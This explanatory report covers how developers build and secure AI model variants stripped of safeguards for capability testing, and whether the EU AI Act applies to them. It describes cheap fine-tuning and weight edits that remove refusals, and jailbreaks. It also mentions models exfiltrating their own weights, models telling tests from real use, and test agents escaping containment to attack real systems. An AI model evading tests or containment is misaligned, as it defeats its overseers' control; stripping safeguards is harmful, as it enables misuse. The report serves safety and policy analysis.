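# Security obligations for AI model variants stripped of safeguards for capability testing

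## What is a safeguard-stripped model variant, and why is it built?

A safeguard-stripped model variant ("stripped variant") is a version of an AI model with few or no protections against misuse, because the developer removed them, weakened them or never added them. Developers make stripped variants mainly to measure how much the model could help someone cause harm, such as by producing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The public normally cannot use these variants, which raises the question of whether a developer must secure a version it will never release as strictly as the model it sells, or more strictly. European Union law, AI companies' safety policies and some US state laws bear on this question.

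### Where the safeguards sit

A language model is a set of numbers called weights (or parameters), which a computer combines with the user's text to work out a reply. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or change the model. Developers set the weights in two broad stages. Pretraining adjusts them on a very large body of text until the model predicts text well. Post-training adjusts them further so that the model follows instructions and behaves as the developer wants. Post-training also adds ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training.

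During post-training, the developer trains the model on dangerous requests until it refuses them or gives only the harmless part of what the user wanted. This behaviour is part of the weights, so it is copied with them. A classifier is a separate program that reads the conversation and blocks or diverts it when it detects a forbidden subject. It runs on the developer's servers, so someone who copies the weights does not get it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, combines refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact detection of abuse, according to its *path to astra*. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers for its general-release model Claude Fable 5.2. When they block a request about biology or hacking, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

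### The types of variant

The easiest way to strip a model of safeguards is a *safeguards-off configuration*, in which the developer runs the ordinary model with its external protections switched off. This changes only a setting, not the weights, so it creates no new model file. For example, Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled on a benchmark of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, and that the model rediscovered 81.3% of them.

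A setting of this kind can also separate two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the safety report that accompanies a release) describes them as two configurations with identical weights. Fable is open to everyone, while vetted organisations get Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. The card describes Mythos's safeguards inconsistently, as "more permissive" in one place and absent in another. Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, since switching off classifiers does not affect refusals that come from the weights.

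A *helpful-only variant* is a version of the model that the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The developer can save a copy of the model (a "snapshot" or "checkpoint") during post-training, before the refusal training, or run post-training again without that part. The result is usually a complete second set of weights, as large as the released model's. Some helpful-only variants still have some refusals. OpenAI gave outside testers checkpoints labeled "bio-railfree (helpful-only)", which suggests that it had left out the refusals on biology in particular.

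A *refusal-removed variant* starts from the finished, safeguarded model, which the report's later comparisons call the parent.

The developer either fine-tunes that parent model, training it a little further on examples of complying with harmful requests, or edits its weights directly. Attackers can do the same to any model whose weights they have.

Stripping a model's safeguards may produce a full new set of weights or only an adapter, a small file of numbers that the computer adds to the parent's weights when it loads the model. In low-rank adaptation, a common form, a table of weights *W* stays unchanged and the adapter supplies two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the model runs on *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With *B* at 4,096 by 16 and *A* at 16 by 4,096, the adapter holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An adapter does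 nothing by itself, but anyone who also has the parent's weights has the whole variant and can merge the two into one file.

To make an *uplift-tuned variant*, the developer trains the model on the dangerous task itself, such as writing software exploits, to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. This training tries to add to the parent model's abilities, whereas the other methods expose abilities it already has. The developer can again store the result as full weights or as an adapter.

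The methods also combine. In the tests of OpenAI's "bio-railfree" checkpoints, the production classifiers were off as well.

### Why testers want the safeguards gone

A refusal leaves the tester with no answer to grade. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether the model, released in September 2026, could help a novice with the laboratory work behind a known biological threat. The model declined some of the questions, so OpenAI reported each score twice, the second time counting every refusal as a success.

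| Test | Score as recorded | Refusals counted as successes | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

On three of the tests the refusals make no difference to the verdict. On the tacit-knowledge test they decide it. That test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, with 16 questions in doubt. The model would have needed 10 of those 16 to reach the threshold. Blind guessing among four options would have brought it about four. The higher score is only an upper bound, and a version that answers the questions would narrow the range. (OpenAI applied its stricter safeguards for biology anyway,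 as a precaution.)

OpenAI did use a helpful-only version to test for a more serious danger, whether the model could help an expert design a new kind of biological threat. This version did not always score higher than the ordinary model. In predicting how mutations change a human protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. In predicting which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals evidently did not hold the ordinary model back on these tasks, but OpenAI could not have distinguished inability from refusal without testing the helpful-only version too.

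Anthropic had the same difficulty with Mythos 5.1. Its exercises with human experts and some of its automated biology tests were "prone to refusal-based underperformance", so Anthropic took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. That snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, and Anthropic thinks some of the faults the experts noticed, such as overoptimistic plans and guessed doses, may be more pronounced in it than in the final model. Sometimes, though, testers can measure only the helpful-only version. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, so the usable finding came from the helpful-only version, which fell well short of running one by itself.

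Classifiers also distort scores. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over partway through. The article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that the switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response. An evaluator who missed that entry would have credited Fable 5 with work done by Opus 4.8.

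The other reason to test without safeguards is that attackers may get past them, either with a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") or, if they have the weights, by training the model not to refuse. A low score that depends on refusals is therefore reassuring only as long as the refusals hold. Developers also use these scores to decide how strong the safeguards must be, so a test that relied on the safeguards would be circular. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Tests of a stripped model can still underestimate its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and a helpful-only variant may do that too.

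### The duty to elicit

Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out a model's full capability during a test. It is close to a legal duty for the most capable models on the EU market. The EU's AI Act places special obligations on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its class for the most advanced models, and a July 2025 code of practice explains how to meet them. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls the code voluntary but adequate for demonstrating compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only its Safety and Security chapter, which is the part relevant to stripped variants ("the Code" from here on).

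The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories in Appendix 3.2 to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, and to at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario under study. Skilful prompting may be enough to match an amateur with a chat account, but for a group that has stolen the weights, the developer has to consider everything the group could do to them, including further training. The appendix lists fine-tuning only as an example, so a developer may choose another method that elicits as much.

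Appendix 3.3 adds a test of the safeguards themselves under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. A developer whose fine-tuning attack on its own model succeeds has made a refusal-removed variant.

Appendix 3.4 requires that testers have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". (A safety mitigation limits what a model will do for its users, whereas a security mitigation protects it from theft and unauthorised access.) A developer that has a helpful-only version must therefore let its testers use it where their work calls for it, and Appendix 3.5 extends the same standard of access to independent outside evaluators. These appendices don't expressly require a developer to build a helpful-only version, but a developer without one must still give its testers whichever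 version it has with the fewest safety mitigations.

In practice, the gap is narrower than the wording suggests. Appendix 3.4 also requires enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower capability estimates. A developer could try to do this with jailbreaks or adjusted scores like OpenAI's, but neither can be relied on to match what an opponent could achieve by retraining the model. If the risk scenario includes such an opponent, the duty in Appendix 3.2 will probably lead the developer to make some kind of stripped variant, whether or not the developer calls it helpful-only.

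### Three routes to harm

*Theft* is the most familiar danger. If an outsider or a disloyal employee copies the weights out of secure storage, the developer can no longer control their use. What a thief can take depends on the type of variant. A helpful-only variant with its own full weights is a second complete model to steal. An adapter is usable only with the parent's weights, so a thief needs both. A safeguards-off configuration adds no file, so a thief can take only the ordinary model, with its refusals still in place.

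*Misuse by a person with access* does not require copying the model. An employee, contractor or outside tester can ask the variant dangerous questions through the access the developer provided, and get answers that the released model would have withheld. Some of these people work outside the company. Anthropic, for example, has external evaluators test versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. A safeguards-off configuration matters for this kind of misuse, even though it gives a thief nothing new.

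*Action outside the test environment* can happen without anyone intending harm. Testers often run a variant as an agent, a program that carries out tasks with software tools, and some of those tasks involve breaking into computers. If containment (the barriers between the running model and outside systems) fails, the agent may attack a real system. Several developers had incidents of this kind in 2026.

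A single event can be both a theft and a failure of containment. Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration as the removal of weights from secure storage, whether by an unauthorised person or by the model itself, and they count AI models among the possible "insider threats". But the two risks need different defences. Encrypting the stored weights hinders a thief but not an authorised tester with bad intentions. Cutting a test machine off from the internet holds back an agent, but an employee with access to the file can still copy it.

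## How much danger does a stripped variant add to that of the ordinary model?

A stripped variant answers requests that the ordinary model refuses, but it may add little danger if the concern is theft. A thief who copies the ordinary model's weights can retrain them, and if removing the refusals is easy, the thief will soon have something close to the variant. A developer that already protects the ordinary model well would then gain little by protecting the variant better. This argument depends on how easily a thief can strip the ordinary model and how close the result comes to the developer's variant.

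### The price of removing refusals

Removing a model's safeguards was already cheap in 2023. In an experiment that year, cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, a model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an even cheaper case from the same period, in which researchers compromised a closed OpenAI model for less than $0.20 through the company's paid fine-tuning service, without access to the weights.

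Those models are long obsolete, but the price has stayed low. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (October 2026) puts the total cost of refusal-weakening adapters for two newer models, one of them OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about $35. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) reports training a deliberately harmful version of a model with 7 billion weights in 62 seconds on four high-end chips. A stolen frontier model would cost more to strip, because it would be larger and the thief would have to find machines without attracting attention. The cost would still be far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that, according to Bengio and colleagues, it takes to develop a leading closed model.

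People have already fine-tuned versions of thousands of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) specifically to disable the safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

The low price of stripping safeguards matters more because the process need not ruin the model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, mostly with 8 billion weights or fewer. An automated grader then scored from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly each model complied with harmful requests. The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test. On every model, at least one such attack pushed the harm score above 0.74. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion weights reached 0.86 and 0.93,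 slightly higher than their 8-billion-weight relatives under the same attack.

### What removal exposes

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, separated what a model knows from what it is willing to answer. They took Meta's Llama-3 models and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, and removed the safeguards in two ways: by fine-tuning, and by a direct edit of the weights that needs no training. (The 405-billion model was too large for their direct edit.) They tested knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them harmless in themselves. Since they read off which option had the highest probability, a refusal could not hide the answer. To test compliance they asked 1,111 openly harmful questions. The product of the two results served as a rough measure of danger:

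effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

On the biology questions, accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance usually started below 5% and rose to as much as 95%. For a model with 85% accuracy, a rise in compliance from 5% to 95% increases the product of accuracy and compliance from about 0.04 to about 0.81. Dombrowski and colleagues call this difference the safety gap. It grew with model size because the larger models had more knowledge that users couldn't get while the models refused.

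The flat accuracy matters more to the theft argument than the jump in compliance. The dangerous knowledge was already in the parent's weights, so a helpful-only variant contains little that a thief could not get out of the parent. An automated judge rated fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the loss shrank in larger models and the direct edit caused almost none. A thief who stripped the parent's safeguards would therefore end up with a worse model than the developer's own variant only if they did it clumsily.

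The study covers only two families of models, with fairly simple safeguards. Its measure is also a proxy for danger, since a model can do well on harmless questions about virology and still be of little use to someone trying to grow a virus.

### What further training adds

An uplift-tuned variant may have capabilities that its parent lacks. OpenAI ran the fullest public test of this when it attacked its own model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing the weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

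They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they trained it further to use a web browser and work through specialist material, some of it from OpenAI's internal collections. They note that assembling some of this material probably takes more expertise than a novice has. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

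The biology scores rose substantially. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the tuned model exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. The tuned model remained below the expert level of 54% at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had built training data to address that weakness. It scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. The two scored roughly the same in outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio.

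The training barely improved cybersecurity performance. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version got through a simulated network without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as using time poorly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

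OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the tuned versions stayed below the "High" capability level. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The company released the ordinary weights and kept the tuned ones private (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

The biology results from Wallace and colleagues support guarding uplift-tuned variants less strongly than they first appear to. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. A thief who stole the ordinary model could remove its refusals for a few dollars and add browsing with ordinary software. The expensive specialist training added only a modest further gain. They acknowledge, however, that they may have fallen short of the worst case because they used small training sets and simple tools, and did not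 try to put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

The cybersecurity result is also out of date, because gpt-oss was held back by a general weakness that newer models have largely overcome. In a joint test by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the best US models completed on average 28.5 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network. Specialised training might improve a model more if it can already carry out long tasks.

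Later studies found larger gains where the starting model lacked the knowledge. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between open models and an unrestricted frontier model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) finds that fine-tuning may bring back dangerous abilities that developers had tried to keep out of genetic-sequence models by filtering the training data. Neither paper tests a frontier model that its own developer has tuned towards harm, which is the variant a thief would most want.

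### The added risk as a formula

The argument from theft can be written as a subtraction:

added risk from theft = *p* × (*H*_variant − *H*_parent)

*p* is the chance that a thief takes the weights. *H*_variant is the expected harm if the thief gets the variant, and *H*_parent is the expected harm if the same thief gets only the parent, strips it and does any further training they can manage. The risk *p* × *H*_parent exists whether or not the developer makes a variant, so the formula leaves it out. Any value for *p* is a judgement, since Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

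Theft is only part of the risk. An employee or outside tester who can query the variant but not copy it has no weights to retrain, so the refusals and classifiers of the ordinary model are a real obstacle, and the variant takes them away. That calls for a second term:

total added risk = *p* × (*H*_variant − *H*_parent) + *a* × *M*

*a* is the chance that someone with access misuses the variant, and *M* is the expected harm beyond what the same person could do with the ordinary model.

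The following example uses invented numbers throughout. Say that *p* is 2% a year, *a* is 1% a year, and the stripped parent would do 1,000 units of harm in a thief's hands. The theft risk from the parent alone is then 20 units a year. The variants add this much:

| Variant (all figures invented) | *H*_variant − *H*_parent | Theft term | *M* | Misuse term | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards-off configuration | 0 | 0 | 150 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
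| Helpful-only or refusal-removed | 10 | 0.2 | 200 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Uplift-tuned | 300 | 6.0 | 300 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

A safeguards-off configuration adds no theft risk because it adds no file to steal. A helpful-only variant adds a little, since it saves a thief the work of removing the safeguards and perhaps some loss of quality in doing so. A refusal-removed variant adds about as little, because a thief who stole the ordinary model could be expected to remove its refusals anyway. For both variants, misuse by someone with a login is a larger danger than theft, ten times larger in this example. A developer worried about these variants should therefore put any additional money into controlling who may query them and recording what those people ask.

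With the uplift-tuned variant, theft becomes the larger term, by an amount that depends on the thief. A state that can pay millions for computing and employ its own biologists could repeat the training on a stolen parent model, which brings the 300 back towards zero. The variant is worth most to a thief who can get the weights but can't repeat the training, such as a disloyal engineer or a criminal gang. The variant's training data needs guarding too, because a thief could use it on another model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly argues that every stage of any model's development, from data to post-training, should in principle be protected, although the finished weights are the most likely target.

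### Why an adapter needs its parent

The table covers cases where whoever steals the variant gets a working model. A stolen adapter does not work by itself, because it holds only the variant's differences from the parent model.

In *W* + *BA*, the product *BA* gives the change to each number in the parent's table *W* but not the number itself, like a list of corrections without the book. The thief cannot work out *W* from *BA*, because the same *BA* could be added to any *W* of the right size. With the thin tables of the earlier example, the adapter can also affect a layer's output in only 16 independent directions out of 4,096. That may be enough to steer a model away from refusing, but it is far from enough to store what the model knows about language or biology. If the thief added *BA* to an unrelated model, it would change numbers it was not made for.

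An adapter might also work on a close relative of its parent model, such as a slightly later snapshot. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a defence called PATCHER, which represents an attack as an adapter does, as the retrained weights minus the original ones. PATCHER computes this difference once and adds it to several successive versions of the model during training, and the difference remains a useful stand-in for a fresh attack.

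For an adapter, *p* is the chance that the thief gets both the adapter and the parent model. If each had a 2% chance of theft and the two chances were independent, the combined chance would be 0.04%, and the theft term for the uplift-tuned variant in the example would fall from 6 units to 0.12. In practice the chances are seldom independent, because one administrator may be able to reach both stores, and the test machine has to load both files to run the variant. Storing the files separately gives no benefit if the adapter is merged into the parent or if the parent's weights are public. If OpenAI had kept its biology-tuned gpt-oss as an adapter and the adapter had been stolen, the thief could simply have downloaded the parent.

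### Where the argument can fail

The subtraction in the formula assumes that the variant is no easier to steal than the parent. But test versions often have to be sent to evaluation teams and sometimes to outside partners, and a copy on a less secure server adds another chance of theft. Suppose, in the invented example, that it adds a 1% chance of losing the helpful-only variant to a thief who would otherwise have got nothing. Because that thief would not have had the parent, nothing is subtracted, and the added risk is 1% of 1,010, or 10.1 units, about fifty times the original theft term. That safeguards are easy to strip may therefore be a reason not to protect a helpful-only variant more than its parent, but it is not a reason to protect it less.

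Some thieves may also be unable to strip a model of its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or the incentive to do so. A crude attempt can also damage the model. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose and maximised the harm score alone, one 8-billion-weight model fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. It complied with nearly everything but was of little use. They found their successful attacks by trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack.

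The objection can change the result considerably. If a fifth of the thieves in the example cannot strip the parent, and the intact parent does only 100 units of harm in their hands, *H*_parent falls to 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 100 = 820. If the helpful-only variant still does 1,010 units of harm in anyone's hands, the theft term rises from 0.2 to 3.8. A fifth is probably too high for frontier models. Someone able to steal one and run it on a rack of specialised chips can probably fine-tune away its safeguards or find someone who can, though this is less certain for an insider who copies a file on impulse. If the thief posts the weights online, the safeguards need to be removed only once.

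Another objection is that both harms in the formula are too high, because a would-be thief can already download an open model for free. On this view, what matters is *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The marginal risk of a variant depends on how much more capable it is than the best open model, and in July 2026 that gap was large in cybersecurity. Shortly before the planned release of the weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, UK AISI / CAISI compared it with closed US models whose outside safeguards had been switched off. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step network attack. In a test of 41 browser vulnerabilities, it never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so 20 times on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.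 A thief would gain a great deal from a leading closed model but hardly anything from a variant weaker than Kimi K3. The EU's Code bases an exemption on this kind of comparison. But the baseline changes with every open release, and Bengio and colleagues warn that several increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable.

The objection most likely to gain force is that safeguards may become harder to remove. Awkwardly for the formula, a developer who hardens its released model lowers *H*_parent and so makes an unhardened helpful-only copy more attractive. If hardening halved the harm from a stolen parent in the example to 500 units, the theft term for the helpful-only variant would rise from 0.2 to 10.2.

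This has mostly not been achieved yet. Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences of this kind and found that none withstood full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful. Against a deliberately weakened attack, one well-tuned defence cut the harm score of a model with 8 billion weights from 0.56 to 0.07. PATCHER's results are similarly uneven. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, it lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 56% to 18% after one attack, but only from 76% to 71% after another.

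Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to stop a model from learning a forbidden subject later, which would hinder uplift-tuning as well. They show that ordinary "unlearning", which suppresses what a model already knows, does not do this because it changes the model's outputs but leaves open the internal routes through which new training works. On a test of how much forbidden text one could extract, a suppressed model scored 0.03 on release and 0.26 after an attacker's fine-tuning. Their method finds the routes that such training would use and pushes them into a range where the training signal is close to zero. It resisted better than the older methods. Casper and colleagues expect that an attacker with enough fine-tuning and enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only increase the effort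 required.

The danger a stripped variant adds depends partly on when in training the developer adds the protection. A helpful-only snapshot saved before late post-training hardening lacks that hardening, which widens the difference in danger between it and the parent. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data keeps the knowledge out of both models, so the difference stays small. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues find the evidence mixed. The effect of filtering out whole scientific fields seems to last, while that of filtering for narrower topics or for attitudes such as refusal does not. Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect from halving some of the biology data for gpt-oss. Where filtering works, an uplift-tuned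 variant that adds the missing knowledge is the only version of the model that has it, and *H*_variant − *H*_parent is then at its largest.

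## Does the EU AI Act reach a variant that is never released?

The EU AI Act has no rule specifically for stripped variants, so any obligation to secure one depends on the Act's general security duty for the most capable models, and on whether the Act covers a version that only testers see. The duty very probably covers a variant of a model already on sale in the EU. The relevant texts support conflicting answers for a variant of an unreleased model, and the European Commission has only begun to find out how far its powers extend.

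### What the duty demands

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps.

The article doesn't define "adequate", but Recital 115 partly explains it. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. Under Recital 115, providers should consider "accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures", cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. They could secure weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with controls that suit "the risks involved", and protection should extend, "if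 appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle".

Neither text makes protection depend on whether the public can use a particular copy. If the duty applies to a stripped variant, the reference to risk also affects how strict the protection must be. An uplift-tuned variant would need stronger protection against theft than its parent, while a safeguards-off configuration would need only tighter control over who can query it. This assumes that the variant is part of "the model" in Article 55, which is the disputed point.

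### The argument for coverage

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the start of a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run. They count everything the provider later develops from that run, or has someone develop on its behalf, as part of the same model, "whether before or after the model has been placed on the market". A footnote includes fine-tuning among the steps that may follow the run. On this reading, a helpful-only snapshot, a refusal-removed copy and an uplift-tuned adapter are all stages of their parent model, so it doesn't matter that the developer never released the variant as long as it released the parent.

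Other parts of the Act also apply before a model is released. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run begins. It would be odd for the Act to require notice of a model at that stage but not require the company to secure it until release.

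However, the guidelines do not bind providers. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The lifecycle passage also addresses a different problem, which is that techniques such as merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. It does not discuss versions built for testing.

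Drawing the line at pre-training also has a strange result. Suppose a developer filters hazardous documents out of its training data, then pre-trains a second model on the unfiltered data to measure the effect of the filtering. The second model would count as separate because it has its own pre-training run, and it would never be released. It could be more dangerous than an adapter trained in an afternoon, yet only the adapter would share the released model's legal status.

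### The argument against coverage

Article 2(8) provides that the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" regarding AI models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Other EU law still applies to such work, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Measuring a model's capabilities in a closed test environment is plainly testing. This holds even if the test serves a commercial launch, because Recital 25 also applies the exclusion to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity".

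The Act's definitions lead to the same result. Under Article 3(63), a model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it is placed on the market is not a "general-purpose AI model". Article 3(3) defines a provider of a general-purpose AI model as someone who develops it *and* places it on the market. Until the model is placed on the market, its developer can argue that it is not a general-purpose AI model in the legal sense and that there is no provider bound by Article 55.

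A separate exclusion, Article 2(6), covers models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research, and it has no time limit. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented testing, which the Act excludes only before the product is on the market. A variant meant to help a company decide how to release a product looks much more like product-oriented testing, even if the company built it only for experiments.

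Recital 97 gives developers only limited relief. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" on which no product or service for outsiders depends, and when the use does not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". However, the recital then excludes models used before their market launch solely for research, development and prototyping.

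The Commission has not been entirely consistent about internal use. Its 2024 questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, limit the internal-use exemption to models without systemic risk. Its 2025 guidelines list internal use as a way of placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU, but the list has no separate entry for systemic risk. The word "relevant" is also ambiguous. If the obligations begin only when a model reaches the market, a developer can argue that none of them is relevant before then.

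Where the two arguments actually conflict, Article 2(8) should prevail, because it is binding law and the lifecycle argument rests on recitals and non-binding guidelines. But Article 2(8) excludes only activity before a model is put on the market, so the exclusion no longer applies to a model that is already on sale.

### How the two readings apply

| Variant | If all versions are one model | If Article 2(8) governs | Likelier result |
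|---|---|---|---|
| Of a model already on the EU market | Covered | Outside only if the variant counts as a separate model | Covered |
| Tested before its parent's release | Covered from pre-training onwards | Outside until the release | Outside during the test, covered after the release if the developer keeps it |
| Of a model meant only for internal use | Covered if the internal use counts as placing on the market | Outside | Unsettled |

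*A variant of a model already on the market.* Under the Commission's guidelines, a helpful-only copy of such a model is not a separate, unsold model, so the duty covers it. The developer would probably also have to report a theft of the copy, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, counts the exfiltration of a model's weights as a "serious incident" under Article 55(1)(c). However, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, and the Commission applies that date to such a model's whole lifecycle. A developer that still keeps a helpful-only version of an older model can therefore claim the extra time for it, even if it would be easy to steal.

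Article 2(8) fits best when a variant is tested before its parent's release, but it may apply only briefly. If the developer keeps the variant after launch, the variant becomes part of a model on the market and the security duty applies to it, even though the file has not changed. The developer therefore needs to know on launch day which test versions exist and where they are stored.

The exclusion may not cover an incremental release. If a company sells one version of a model and is testing the next, built from the same pre-training run, both versions are one model under the Commission's definition, and that model is already on the market. Only a variant from a new pre-training run would clearly precede its model's placement on the market. A limited launch can also end the exclusion, because the Act treats any supply for use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or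 free, as making the model available there. A company that gives a preview to a few European customers has probably placed the model on the market. Launching only in the United States does not do so unless someone builds the model into a product for the EU and the company has not clearly ruled that out.

It is harder to say whether, once the parent is released, the duty also covers the period before release. Suppose a developer stored a helpful-only variant carelessly in March, lost it in April and launched the parent in May. The Commission could argue that the lifecycle began with pre-training and the developer therefore owed protection throughout, while the developer could argue that the Act did not apply to its testing in April. The text of Article 2(8) favours the developer, but the exclusion is for activities, and a court might doubt that leaving a file on a server for months after a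 test counts as testing.

*Variants of internal-only models.* Companies may keep their most capable models in-house for months or permanently, and use them to write code or develop other models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments for and against the Act covering such models. The main obstacle to coverage is Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to AI *systems* that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but to general-purpose *models* only when a provider places them on the market.

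Pistillo's most persuasive argument that the Act reaches an unreleased model relies on the system built around it. If a developer builds its internal model into a coding agent and gives the agent to staff in a European office, the agent has been put into service, because the Act defines that term to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Article 55 would then apply to the internal model and, under the Commission's lifecycle approach, to its stripped variants.

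The argument is reasonable but has weaknesses. It relies on a recital to widen an article, and the next sentence of that recital exempts purely internal processes, subject to the disputed words about systemic risk. It also requires a connection with Europe. If every user is in California and no output reaches the EU, the argument based on a European office is unavailable. Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that "placing on the market" already includes use in the provider's own business, but he accepts that this would erase most of the difference between the two terms. He concludes that the Act covers internal deployment, except for models used only for scientific research, and that it does not cover testing before internal deployment.

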